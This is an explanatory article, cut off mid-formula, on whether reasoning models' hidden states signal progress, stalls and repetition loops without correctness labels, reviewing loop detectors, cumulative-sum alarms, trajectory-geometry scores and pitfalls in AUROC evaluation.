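# Can reasoning models judge their own progress from their internal states, without labels?

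## What it means for a model to judge its own progress without labels

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. On a competition math problem, such a model sets up equations, tries a case, checks it, and tries another approach before answering. This lets it solve problems it would get wrong if it answered right away. But some of the writing is wasted. The model may rewrite one equation for pages, repeat a sentence until it reaches its length limit, or keep checking its work long after it has found the right answer.

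A person reading a model's reasoning could often tell whether it was making progress, but the texts are very long. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the length for difficult mathematics questions at 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The text is also an imperfect record of the computation behind it. Researchers have therefore turned to the numbers inside the model to find out whether they show, while the model is still writing and without anyone supplying the right answer, that an attempt is making progress.

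### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model writes one token at a time. It turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every vector, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. A trace is the text of one whole chain of thought, and a trajectory is the sequence of hidden states the model computes while writing it.

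At the top of the stack the model converts the latest token's hidden state into a score for every entry in its vocabulary. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens*, write this as

z = h · Wᵀ,  p = softmax(z)

where h is the hidden state at the last layer, W is a fixed matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, and softmax is a function that turns any list of numbers into probabilities adding up to one. The software draws the next token at random from p, appends it to the text, and starts again. Because of the random draw, the same problem gives a different trace each time, some ending right and some wrong. Anyone can also cut a trace at any point and let the model finish it again and again.

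An observer who has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can record every hidden state at every layer, every score and every probability. A model with 40 layers and vectors of 5,000 numbers produces 200,000 hidden-state numbers per token, or two billion over a trace of 10,000 tokens. Customers who use a model through a company's interface usually see only text, so the research relies on models with published weights. Most of these have between 0.6 and 32 billion weights and are probably far smaller than the leading systems.

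Two billion numbers are too many to examine, so every method discards most of them. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each passage that contains an answer. *Tracing the Traces* (Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues, 2025) keeps all layers but averages the hidden states over blocks of 500 tokens. These choices matter because a loop of 50 tokens disappears in a 500-token average.

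### Progress, and the ways of making none

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, define the progress of a step as the change it brings in the chance of ending with a correct answer:

progress of step t = V(t) − V(t − 1)

V(t) is the chance that the model succeeds if it continues from the end of step t. Ranking partial solutions by V(t) can favor a different step than ranking them by the change in V(t). In one example, a step lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while a step in a different partial solution raises it by 0.20. A search that ranks partial solutions by V(t) alone keeps the harmful step, because its partial solution had a higher chance of success to begin with.

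Researchers can't compute V exactly, so they estimate it by cutting the trace at a point, sampling many continuations and counting the correct ones. Bachmann and colleagues sample 128 from each point. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses 8 or 16, which takes less compute but gives a much rougher estimate. If the true chance is one half, the standard error is about 18 percentage points with 8 continuations and about 4 with 128. Counting correct continuations needs the right answer, so testing a signal against V requires labels even if computing the signal doesn't.

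Progress in this sense depends on the model as well as the step. If a model can solve a problem from any point in its reasoning, no step makes measurable progress. Even in traces that end in the right answer, the model's chance of solving the problem often doesn't rise steadily. Bachmann and colleagues examined such traces on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, that the model did not always solve. They classed 36% of the traces from Qwen3-32B as monotonic, and 15% of those from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

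A *stall* is a stretch without progress while the answer is still unsettled. It can occur without repeated text. *NeuReasoner* (2026) instructs a language model acting as judge to count a trace as stagnant if it spends three or more paragraphs on steps such as rewriting x = 5 − y as y = 5 − x and then as x + y = 5, or switching back and forth between two methods without ruling anything out. A long multiplication that the model always gets right leaves the chance of success unchanged, as Bachmann and colleagues point out, but the model cannot skip it. The multiplication therefore counts as a stall under the definition above, even though a monitor should not interrupt it.

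In a *loop*, the model repeats the same statements or digits. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) finds that models repeat themselves in meaning before they repeat the same words, so a stall can gradually turn into a loop.

A *wrong path* is different again, because the text moves along normally. Subhnil and colleagues describe a trace that sets up a valid approach, makes a sign error, and then develops the consequences. The chance of success is high before the error, then falls to near zero and stays there, so the rest of the trace has the same success curve as a hopeless stall. However, when Subhnil and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights on hard mathematics, more than half of the incorrect traces never had more than a 10% chance of success.

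In *needless continuation*, the model has found the right answer but keeps writing, so V stays high and flat. The change in V is also zero in a stall, so only the level of V distinguishes the two.

### How much label is in a label-free signal

A correctness label is outside information about whether an answer or a step is right. Everyone in this field uses such labels to check a signal afterwards, which is reasonable. The methods differ in how much they use labels to build the signal.

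Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, state the strict standard that a score may depend on the question, the model and its output, but not on the true answer. Their own score is a fixed formula that requires no training. It averages each layer's hidden states over the whole response, then measures the distance and angle between the resulting vectors from one layer to the next. The simpler version adds the distances and subtracts the angles. Wang and colleagues chose to subtract the angles after comparing right and wrong answers from one model on four datasets, so they did use labels to design the formula before fixing it.

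Other methods train on *labels derived from the text*. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) divided each finished trace into ten equal parts and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states, to tell which part a token came from. Their best probe was right 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. These labels can be made without knowing the answer to any problem. But position is a poor measure of progress, because a trace that spends its second half going in circles still gets labels that climb from 0 to 100%. The researchers also warn that their probe may partly be picking up token position and expected length.

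A third group takes a fixed formula and uses *correctness labels only to choose its sign or its threshold*. One score from Vilas and colleagues adds up how far the hidden states move over a trace. The total was lower for correct traces, so Vilas and colleagues reversed the sign. They also used labelled traces to choose the value above which to accept an answer. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) built a score from the average movement per token, which is higher for correct traces. The directions may differ because a total grows with trace length and an average does not. Without labels, it would have been hard to guess either direction beforehand.

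A *probe trained on correctness labels* is the furthest from judging progress without labels. Zhang and colleagues cut traces into passages that each contain an answer, had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compare each answer with the true one, and trained a small network to predict the verdict from the hidden state. The trained probe runs on new problems without labels, so it is easy to call it label-free even though its training used them. The detector in *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) can be misdescribed in the same way, because it reads only raw hidden states but learns from a "teacher" built with step-by-step correctness labels.

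Fixed formulas count as working without labels, and so do probes trained on text-derived labels, as long as nobody treats position or repetition as a measure of correctness. A formula that needs labels to set its sign or threshold is a borderline case, because labels are needed to make a decision from the score but not to compute it. A probe trained on correctness labels does not count, even if it needs no labels once trained. This also applies when the labels come from a model instead of people. Ma and colleagues call their evaluation free of human annotation because another trained model marks each step right or wrong, but those marks are still correctness labels.

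### Reading a signal and using it

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from conflating three claims: that an observer can read progress or correctness from a model's hidden states, that this reading needs no labels, and that the model itself uses the signal, for example by changing its approach when stuck. The third claim is the strongest, and none of them follows from the others. Zhang and colleagues support the first claim, using labels, and conclude that the models they studied encode correctness but fail to exploit it. Strictly speaking, "judging its own progress" requires the model to use the signal, and most of the experiments do not test that.

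The distinction has a history in psychology. In 1990 Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens described metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, as an exchange between an object level that does the task and a meta-level that supervises it. The meta-level monitors the object level by receiving information from it, and controls it by sending instructions back. A student is monitoring when she notices that she is making no progress on an exam question, and exercises control when she moves on to the next one. *Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) implements the two levels as separate models, with a reasoning model at the object level and a second language model at the meta-level. The second model steps in at regular intervals, or when words such as "wait" and "alternatively" become too frequent, and checks for lack of progress, loops and needless changes of strategy. It gets all of its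 information from the text. A researcher who reads hidden states also acts as the meta-level, but with better access to the object level.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues studied a related question, whether language models can predict if their own answers are correct. The field has since grown, but Liu, Gani and colleagues find no clear definition of metacognition for language models in their 2026 survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*. They sort the ways of measuring it into tests borrowed from psychology, experiments in which a model must report or alter its own activations, measures of confidence, task-specific tests, and interpretability, which includes hidden-state signals. They also report that DeepSeek-R1 cannot detect the length of its own traces, while smaller models distilled from it keep reliable internal estimates of how far along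 they are. They suggest that the models differ fundamentally, but the results could also reflect a difference between what a model can report and what an observer can read from its internal states.

### AUROC

Most studies of these signals report accuracy as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a score ranks a random correct trace above a random incorrect one. Suppose three correct traces score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The correct trace scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score that ranks every pair correctly has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Reversing the sign of the score turns 0.83 into 0.17, so the choice of sign matters.

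For a sense of the usual AUROC range, the three movement scores of Vilas and colleagues average between 0.71 and 0.74, and the entropy of the model's answer, a common measure of its uncertainty, averages 0.44 in the same experiments. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so multiplying them all by ten does not change it, and a high AUROC does not determine where to set a threshold.

Liu and colleagues add the more serious objection that AUROC mixes how well a model does the task with how well its confidence tracks its success. The M-ratio, a measure from psychology, separates the two, but it generally requires questions with a restricted set of answers and is hard to apply to long, open-ended traces.

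Another weakness appears when the traces come from more than one problem. Suppose that in the example above, the traces with 0.9 and 0.7 belong to an easy problem, which the model always solves, and the other three belong to a hard one. A pooled evaluation scores all five together and gives an AUROC of 0.83, as before. A within-problem evaluation compares correct and incorrect traces only if they come from the same problem. The easy problem drops out because it has no incorrect traces. In the hard problem, the correct trace has a score of 0.4, which is higher than one incorrect trace (0.2) but lower than the other (0.6), so the AUROC falls to 0.5, the value for guessing.

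## What happens inside a model when its reasoning goes in circles

Loops are the easiest kind of stall to study, because a program can find them by comparing parts of the text. Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that tend to provoke loops, to collect many examples. GPT-5 wrote 100 problems of each of seven types. Three types are long calculations (square roots, long division and Newton's method for finding roots), often to hundreds of decimal places. The other four require a model to track many dependent facts: the Tower of Hanoi, path planning on a grid, truth-teller puzzles, and puzzles about what a group of logicians can deduce.

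In one truth-teller puzzle, twelve people each make a statement such as "B is lying" or "At least eight people are lying." The puzzle has exactly two solutions, one with five truth-tellers and one with four, and Qwen3-32B found both by working through the cases. It kept searching only because it assumed there must be one solution, writing that such a puzzle typically has a unique solution and that it must therefore have made a mistake. It looked for the mistake, found none, wrote "I'm at a loss," and tried another approach, which led to the same two solutions. Eventually it repeated one paragraph word for word.

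### From similar sentences to identical ones

Duan and colleagues call a loop made of sentences a *statement loop*, and they describe a typical order of events. The model reaches an impasse, where it neither finds an acceptable answer nor stops. Sentences that begin with "But" or "Wait" then pile up. These words tend to come at points where the reasoning could go several ways, which shows in the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

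H = −Σ p log p

The entropy H is a sum over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal traces, high-entropy words were most frequent just before word-for-word repetition began.

Around the same time, the hidden states begin to repeat while the wording still varies. Duan and colleagues averaged the last layer's hidden states over each sentence and sorted the sentences of each trace into 200 clusters of similar vectors. One cluster contained both "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem." Before a loop, the order of the clusters became periodic, for example 7, 30, 12, 7, 30, 12. This regular order is the evidence, since any trace with more than 200 sentences has to return to some clusters. The evidence comes from plots of individual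 traces from two models, so it is hard to tell how general the pattern is.

A model can repeat the same reasoning in different words. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes edits to models that suppress exact loops. In models with 26 and 31 billion weights, these edits mostly replaced exact loops with reworded ones. In one trace, the model spent thousands of tokens on the title of a single television episode and kept looping even after writing "I am looping." It lacked a fact that suppressing repetition could not supply. A monitor that searches for identical text would miss many reworded loops.

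Once the text does repeat word for word, the entropy falls to nearly zero. Duan and colleagues also compared the hidden states for the same token, such as a "But" at the start of a paragraph, from one cycle to the next. They measured the cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. After several cycles it was close to 1, and the distance between the vectors was close to zero. Duan and colleagues call this a "state collapse", but the hidden states do not stop moving. They still change from each token to the next within a cycle. Only the difference between one cycle and the next disappears.

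*When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) found the same pattern outside mathematics, in reasoning models tested on literary reviews. Of 4,007 failed outputs, 89% contained loops in the reasoning, and the probability of each chosen token rose after the loop began.

### Why a loop keeps going

*Attention* weights determine how much each earlier token contributes when a layer revises a vector. Duan and colleagues found that most of the weight goes to the first few tokens of the text and the most recent ones, so a plot of the weights is V-shaped. This works well in normal writing because the latest sentences usually matter most. In a loop, the latest sentences are copies of each other, so attending to them makes another copy more probable, and that copy then receives a large weight too.

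Duan and colleagues observed this pattern without altering it, so it could be a symptom of looping rather than a cause. In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that it is a cause. When they pushed attention back toward its normal pattern, the loop rate fell by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, although many of their loops came from prompts designed to induce them.

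The sampling method also affects whether a model leaves a loop. Many systems use *top-p sampling*, which keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, and discards the rest. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, point out that if the token that continues the loop has a probability of 0.9 or more, it is the only one left. For a 20-token loop in which each token has a probability of 0.95, the chance of completing another cycle is 0.95²⁰, about 0.36, if the software draws from all tokens, so the model will probably leave the loop soon. With top-p sampling at 0.9, the chance is 1.

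Chen and Wang tested this by feeding eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights passages repeated up to 200 times. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages had become inescapable by the last ten repetitions, compared with none without the cutoff. These repetitions were artificial and did not arise during reasoning, but Duan and colleagues used the same cutoff in their standard setting for open models. The sampling rule may therefore cause part of what looks like a trap inside the model.

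Another sampling setting is the *temperature*, a number T by which the software divides the scores z before turning them into probabilities. A higher T spreads the probability more evenly. At T = 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The figures in *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) show that a model's chance of leaving a loop by itself depends on temperature, although the paper calls leaving unlikely. The researchers split traces at paragraph breaks and counted a passage as repetitive if it was nearly identical to an earlier one. For a model with 7 billion weights on the 2025 AIME, 82% of the passages after repetition began were repetitive under greedy decoding, compared with 14% at a temperature of 0.6.

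### Loops of digits

Duan and colleagues define a *numerical loop* as a repeating sequence of digits that runs for more than 500 tokens in total. These loops do not depend on training for reasoning. On LoopBench, Qwen3-8B produced them in 19% of its outputs, and its base version, which was not trained for reasoning, produced them in 21%. Statement loops appeared in 10% of Qwen3-8B's outputs and 2% of the base version's.

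A numerical loop can also start without an impasse or a run of "But" and "Wait". A long calculation can fill the recent text with repeating digits, and the attention pattern then produces the loop. For example, gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to compute 1/193 to 250 decimal places. It worked through 192 steps of long division and correctly concluded that the digits repeat every 192 places. But when it wrote the digits out, it wrongly repeated a block of 25 digits.

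Repeated digits can be part of a correct answer. One sample problem in LoopBench requires 700 decimal places of √99980001, which is exactly 9999. The correct answer therefore ends in 700 zeros, which would count as a loop for any model that writes one digit per token. Partly for this reason, Duan and colleagues limited their early-warning detector to statement loops.

### Why models start looping

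Attention and sampling explain why a loop continues, but not why the model enters it. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trace the cause to errors in what the model learned. Their main evidence comes from *distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's traces. Under greedy decoding on AIME problems, the student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned the teacher's behavior perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher. The student also looped more on the 20 hardest problems (51%) than on the 20 easiest (13%).

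One way that learning errors can cause loops involves a step that is hard to learn next to one that is easy. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. Restating is easy to imitate because it looks much the same in every proof. The correct step depends on the problem, and suppose the student cannot tell which of n possible steps is the right one. If p is the teacher's probability of restating, training pushes the student to minimize

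−p log q₀ − (1 − p) · (1/n) · Σ log qᵢ

where q₀ is the student's probability of restating and q₁ to qₙ are its probabilities for the n possible steps. The minimum is at

q₀ = p,  qᵢ = (1 − p)/n

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the student restates with probability 0.30 and splits the remaining 0.70 evenly among five possible steps it can't tell apart, giving each 0.14. Greedy decoding therefore picks the restatement, even though the teacher is more than twice as likely to make progress as to restate. After restating, the student faces the same choice again. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, but splitting the probability is enough to cause it, without any attitude to risk.

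To test the idea, Pipis and colleagues trained a small model with about 85 million weights on an artificial graph task. Each problem lists the connections between numbered nodes. A start node leads to a root, which splits into five branches. Each branch leads to a different endpoint, one of which is the goal. At each node, the walks used for training move toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the root has more than one way forward, so choosing a branch there is the hard step. Jumping back is easy because the problem specifies the start node.

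Under greedy decoding, the trained model kept moving back and forth between the start and the root. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of problems, while picking a branch at random would succeed in 20%. At higher temperatures, its accuracy rose to about 20%. Pipis and colleagues then added some wrong branches to the training walks so the model could learn to try more than one. At a temperature of 1, this version reached the goal in 72% of problems, but its walks averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Randomness got the model out of its loops, but the model still hadn't learned the right step. When the branches were shorter, the model learned the right step and the loops almost disappeared.

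Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the task, the training walks choose a branch at random, follow it to the end, and return to the start if they have missed the goal. A perfect learner would give each of the five branches a probability of 0.2. The trained model deviated slightly, giving one branch perhaps 0.25, and its errors were correlated over time, with the same branch ranked highest on 80% of consecutive visits to the start. Greedy decoding always picks the highest-ranked branch, so this small preference led to loops. The model reached the goal in 44% of problems with greedy decoding, compared with about 99% at higher temperatures.

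The model may repeat itself partly because it copies its own earlier choice, but copying can't be the whole explanation, because the second-ranked option, which greedy decoding never takes, also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits. When Pipis and colleagues made the training walks slightly less likely to return to a branch they had already tried, the greedy loops disappeared.

Both patterns have rough counterparts in real traces. On a 2025 AIME problem about pairing twelve letters into two-letter words, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the trace where the final loop began and sampled 50 continuations each from OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's contained a key insight. This resembles how researchers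 estimate V, except that GPT-5 checked for progress instead of a correct final answer.

In another trace, on a problem about divisibility by 22, the student reached a contradiction, started over, and made the same mistake several more times. All 50 of the teacher's continuations from the first contradiction corrected the mistake, compared with 19 of the student's. Later in that trace, the student got stuck again while listing sums. When the teacher continued from there with greedy decoding, it fell into the same loop in all five attempts. Apparently, a long stretch of confused text can cause a model to loop even if that model would not have produced the text itself.

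Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that the graph task is much simpler than real reasoning. Each action in a graph is a move to a specific node, but a proof has no obvious list of possible next steps, which makes it difficult to measure how much probability the model gives to each.

### Forecasting a loop

If sentences circle in meaning before they repeat word for word, the hidden states might give advance warning. Duan and colleagues built a detector to test this. For each sentence i, it averages the last layer's hidden states into one vector hᵢ and computes a score:

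xᵢ = w · hᵢ + b

The weights w and the constant b come from a linear classifier trained to separate sentences inside loops from sentences in normal reasoning. A positive score means that the sentence looks more like part of a loop. Single sentences are unreliable, however, because a normal trace also contains some hesitation. The detector therefore adds up the evidence with the cumulative-sum method, which engineers have long used to notice when a process drifts away from normal:

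Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in normal traces. S rises when a sentence scores above r and falls when it scores below r, but never drops below zero. The detector raises an alarm once S has stayed above a threshold h for several sentences in a row. To set h, Duan and colleagues ran the detector on normal traces and multiplied the highest value of S by a factor between 1.2 and 1.5, depending on the model.

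Suppose that r = −1, that S never rose above 4 in the normal traces, and that the factor is 1.25, so h = 5. The alarm requires three sentences in a row above h. A short run could look like this:

| Sentence | x | x − r | S | Sentences in a row above h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0 |
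| 6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 1 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 11.8 | 3 (alarm) |

Sentence 3 has a positive score, but it doesn't raise S enough to trigger the alarm. From sentence 5 onward the scores stay high, and S rises enough to trigger it at sentence 8.

Duan and colleagues tested the detector on eight models, using at least 50 looping and 50 normal traces for each. It raised an alarm before the repetition began in 64% to 76% of the looping traces, and falsely in 24% to 34% of the normal ones. When it caught a loop early, the average lead was about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens, or roughly 35 to 50 sentences. With only 50 loops, a detection rate of 72% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so most of the differences between models could be chance. Without the rule about several sentences in a row, false alarms rose to between 40% and 62%.

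The detector does not need correct answers. The classifier learns from loop labels derived from the text, and Duan and colleagues set r and h using 50 normal traces per model. In the truth-teller puzzle, the model started looping after it had already written the right answer.

The false-alarm rate is surprisingly high given how Duan and colleagues set the threshold, h. They placed h above the highest value of S in the 50 normal traces, and if new normal traces were similar, only about one in 51 should exceed even that highest value. The choice of r may be one reason. Because r equals the average normal score, S has no tendency to fall during normal reasoning, so a longer trace gives it more chances to rise above h. Setting r somewhat higher would pull S back toward zero but make alarms slower.

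The detection rate may also overstate how well the detector works, because an alarm in a looping trace counts as a success however long before the loop it comes. The detector also goes off in about a quarter to a third of the traces that never loop, so some of its early successes are probably false alarms that happened to precede a loop. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) notes that neither this test nor similar ones measured alarms against a marked onset with a fixed limit on false alarms. Researchers who predict epileptic seizures do set such limits, and they count an alarm only if the seizure follows within a given time.

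It is also unclear how much the hidden states contribute to detection. The main comparison tests the detector with and without the rule about several sentences in a row. Since "But" and "Wait" become more frequent before a loop, a program that counts these words might do nearly as well.

### Recognizing a loop already under way

Recognizing a loop that has already started is much easier than predicting one. Duan and colleagues trained classifiers to separate hidden states inside loops from normal ones, and the AUROC was at least 0.98 for every model they tested. The early alarm's detection and false-alarm rates correspond to an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.75 if the alarm is treated as a yes-or-no score, with ties counted as half. According to *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, a probe by Oladri and colleagues that predicts whether a model will use up its token limit reached only 0.61 on the one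 model tested.

The near-perfect figures are less impressive than they look because both the hidden states and the text are almost identical from one cycle to the next, and at that point an ordinary text comparison could find the loop too. As Xie and colleagues argue, the main advantage of reading hidden states is speed. Comparing each new passage with all earlier ones takes more work as the trace grows, while their detector reads a single hidden state at each paragraph break.

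To train this detector, Xie and colleagues collected traces on 1,000 questions and labelled a passage as repetitive if a small text-comparison model rated its similarity to an earlier one at 0.99 or higher. They then found the point where repetition set in and labelled everything after it as repetitive. These labels come from the text, as do those of Duan and colleagues. For a 7-billion-weight model under greedy decoding, the detector's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.99 on four sets of mathematics and science questions. At a temperature of 0.6, it was at least 0.95 on three of the sets but fell to 0.80 on the 2025 AIME.

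One reasoning trace shows how late such a detector can respond. The model was adding 6,270 and 3,737. The correct sum is 10,007, but a step-by-step calculation had given it 9,997, and it kept returning to the discrepancy. When it mentioned the wrong sum at passage 209, the detector's score, which runs from 0 to 1, was about 0.0000000001. When it wrote almost the same sentence at passage 255, the score was still only 0.00004. By passage 430 the score had reached 1. The detector responded to the accumulated repetition, but barely to the unresolved confusion that had started it.

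Similar wording can also hide real progress. In another trace, the model was checking k = 1, 2, 3 and so on when the detector stopped it at k = 14. Xie and colleagues present this as endless enumeration, but when a search has to go through many cases, each line looks much like the last, and the answer may be only a few cases away.

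## Measuring how far and how directly hidden states move

Loop detectors learn from examples of loops and respond to repetition. A model can also stall without repeating itself, and several groups have looked for a fixed formula that detects this without examples. Most of these formulas are geometric. They treat each hidden state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a trace as a path through that space. The groups hope that paths to right answers have a different shape from paths to wrong ones.

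### Change from one layer to the next

Wang and colleagues published the earliest of these formulas, Chain-of-Embedding, in 2024. They drew an analogy with people, who take a longer mental route to an answer when they think it through than when they answer by intuition. A language model's vectors might likewise take a longer route through the layers when the model answers correctly.

Let h(0), h(1), ..., h(L) be the average hidden states of a response at each layer, where layer 0 holds the input vectors. Each step from one layer to the next has a distance and an angle:

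M(i) = |h(i + 1) − h(i)|

A(i) = the angle between h(i) and h(i + 1)

The bars stand for the length of a vector. The simpler score, CoE-R, divides each distance and angle by its value for the whole trip from layer 0 to layer L, and subtracts:

CoE-R = (1/L) · Σ [ M(i) / |h(L) − h(0)| − A(i) / angle(h(0), h(L)) ]

An unusually large distance or angle can swamp the other term in this sum, so Wang and colleagues added a second version:

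CoE-C = (1/L) · √[ (Σ M(i) cos A(i))² + (Σ M(i) sin A(i))² ]

CoE-C represents each step as an arrow in a plane, with length M(i) and direction A(i), and takes the length of the average arrow. For two arrows of length 1, the result is 1 if they point the same way and 0.71 if their directions differ by 90 degrees, because they partly cancel. Adding the same amount to every angle doesn't change the result, so CoE-C depends mainly on the distances M(i).

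Wang and colleagues tested both scores on seven chat models with 7 to 72 billion weights. On mathematics, the average AUROC was 0.75 for CoE-C and 0.69 for CoE-R. Entropy, the best of the ten existing methods they tested, averaged 0.66. On questions about reasoning, knowledge and reading comprehension, the average AUROCs of CoE-C and CoE-R were between 0.63 and 0.67.

The formula has a basic weakness for judging progress because it averages over all the tokens before measuring anything. Shuffling the hidden states in time would leave the score unchanged, so a trace that stalls halfway can look the same as one that stalls at the start.

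### Change from one segment to the next

Vilas and colleagues keep the order. They cut a trace into N segments of 500 tokens and average the hidden states in each, which gives a series of points s(1), s(2), ..., s(N) at every layer. Two kinds of arrow connect these points:

drift: u = s(N) − s(1)

update: v(i) = s(i) − s(i − 1)

The drift goes straight from the first segment to the last, and each update goes from one segment to the next. The three Latent-Trajectory scores are

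Net Change = |u| / N

Cumulative Change = Σ |v(i)|

Aligned Change = the average of cos(v(i), u) over all N − 1 updates

Each score is an average over the layers. Net Change is the distance between the start and the end, divided by the number of segments. Cumulative Change is the total distance traveled. Aligned Change measures how closely the updates point in the direction of the drift, and it equals 1 if they all do. In the experiments, correct traces tended to have higher Net and Aligned Change and lower Cumulative Change.

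Three short paths in two dimensions show how the scores behave:

| Path | Points | Net | Cumulative | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (3,0) | 0.75 | 3 | 1 |
| Circling | (0,0), (1,0), (1,1), (0,1) | 0.25 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Stalled | (0,0), (1,0), (1.1,0), (1.2,0) | 0.30 | 1.2 | 1 |

The circling path ends one unit above its start, so its drift points up. The middle update also points up and has a cosine of 1 with the drift, while the other two are at right angles to it and have a cosine of 0, so the average cosine is one third. Net and Aligned Change differ between this path and the direct one, but Cumulative Change is the same for both.

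The stalled path takes one full step and then barely moves, but only Net Change gives it a bad score. Its Aligned Change is perfect because cosine doesn't depend on step size. Its Cumulative Change is the lowest of the three paths, and lower is better on that measure.

A short loop would look like the stalled path rather than the circling one, because averaging over 500 tokens hides the movement within each cycle. The circling path corresponds to slower wandering, such as when a model moves between methods over thousands of tokens and ends up near its starting point.

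### How well the segment scores predicted correct answers

Vilas and colleagues tested three reasoning models with about 14 billion weights each: a version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, and Qwen3-14B. The problems came from GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025 (30 problems) and 180 traveling-salesman problems (TSP), which require finding a short route through 6 to 13 points. Each model wrote five traces per problem.

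The average AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74 are taken over nine combinations of model and dataset, with individual values from 0.63 to 0.95. All the values above 0.9 came from Qwen3 on AIME, the smallest dataset. Without AIME, the averages fall to 0.67 for Net Change, 0.72 for Cumulative Change (with its sign reversed) and 0.69 for Aligned Change. The published results also appear to contain a copying error, because Net and Aligned Change have identical values to three decimal places for Phi-4 on both GPQA and AIME.

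Vilas and colleagues then used the scores to choose answers. Their program samples up to five traces, one at a time, and accepts the first whose score passes a threshold. If none passes, it takes a majority vote. They used correctness labels on 30% of the problems to set the threshold, then tested it on the rest. Compared with always voting over five traces, accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points and token use fell by 48%. The largest gain was on AIME, where Qwen3's accuracy rose from 70.0% with voting to 84.1% with Cumulative Change. With Phi-4 on GPQA, every score did slightly worse than voting.

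The AIME gains are hard to trust. The voting accuracies are exact fractions of all 30 problems, while the accuracies for the new scores are consistent with averages over test sets of 21 problems. If the new scores were tested on these smaller sets, the two methods were compared on different sets of problems, and some of the gain may come from easier test sets. In a set of 21, a single problem also changes the accuracy by almost 5 points.

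The evidence for the token savings is stronger, but the score may not account for all of them. With Qwen3 on GPQA, the program used an average of only 1.42 traces per problem under Net Change, so it usually accepted the first or second. Its accuracy was 63.7%, compared with 64.0% for voting. Always taking the first trace would save even more tokens, but Vilas and colleagues do not report the accuracy of doing so in this comparison.

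### Change from one token to the next

An average over 500 tokens and all layers can hide brief or local changes. Furuya and Tanimura therefore built StALT (Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition), a score that keeps every token. They first mapped where correct and incorrect traces differed in a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B. Movement from token to token differed across many of the upper layers, mostly near the end of the trace, while movement from layer to layer differed at only a few depths.

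StALT uses the layer-to-layer movement to decide which layers count, and the token-to-token movement as the quantity to measure. For token t at layer l, let

D(t, l) = |h(t, l) − h(t − 1, l)|

G(t, l) = |h(t, l) − h(t, l − 1)|

D is the movement since the previous token, and G is the movement since the layer below. A softmax over the layers turns G into weights that add up to 1 at each token:

w(t, l) = exp(G(t, l)/τ) / Σ exp(G(t, j)/τ)

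The sum runs over all layers j, and τ is a constant, normally 1. StALT is then the weighted movement D, averaged over the trace:

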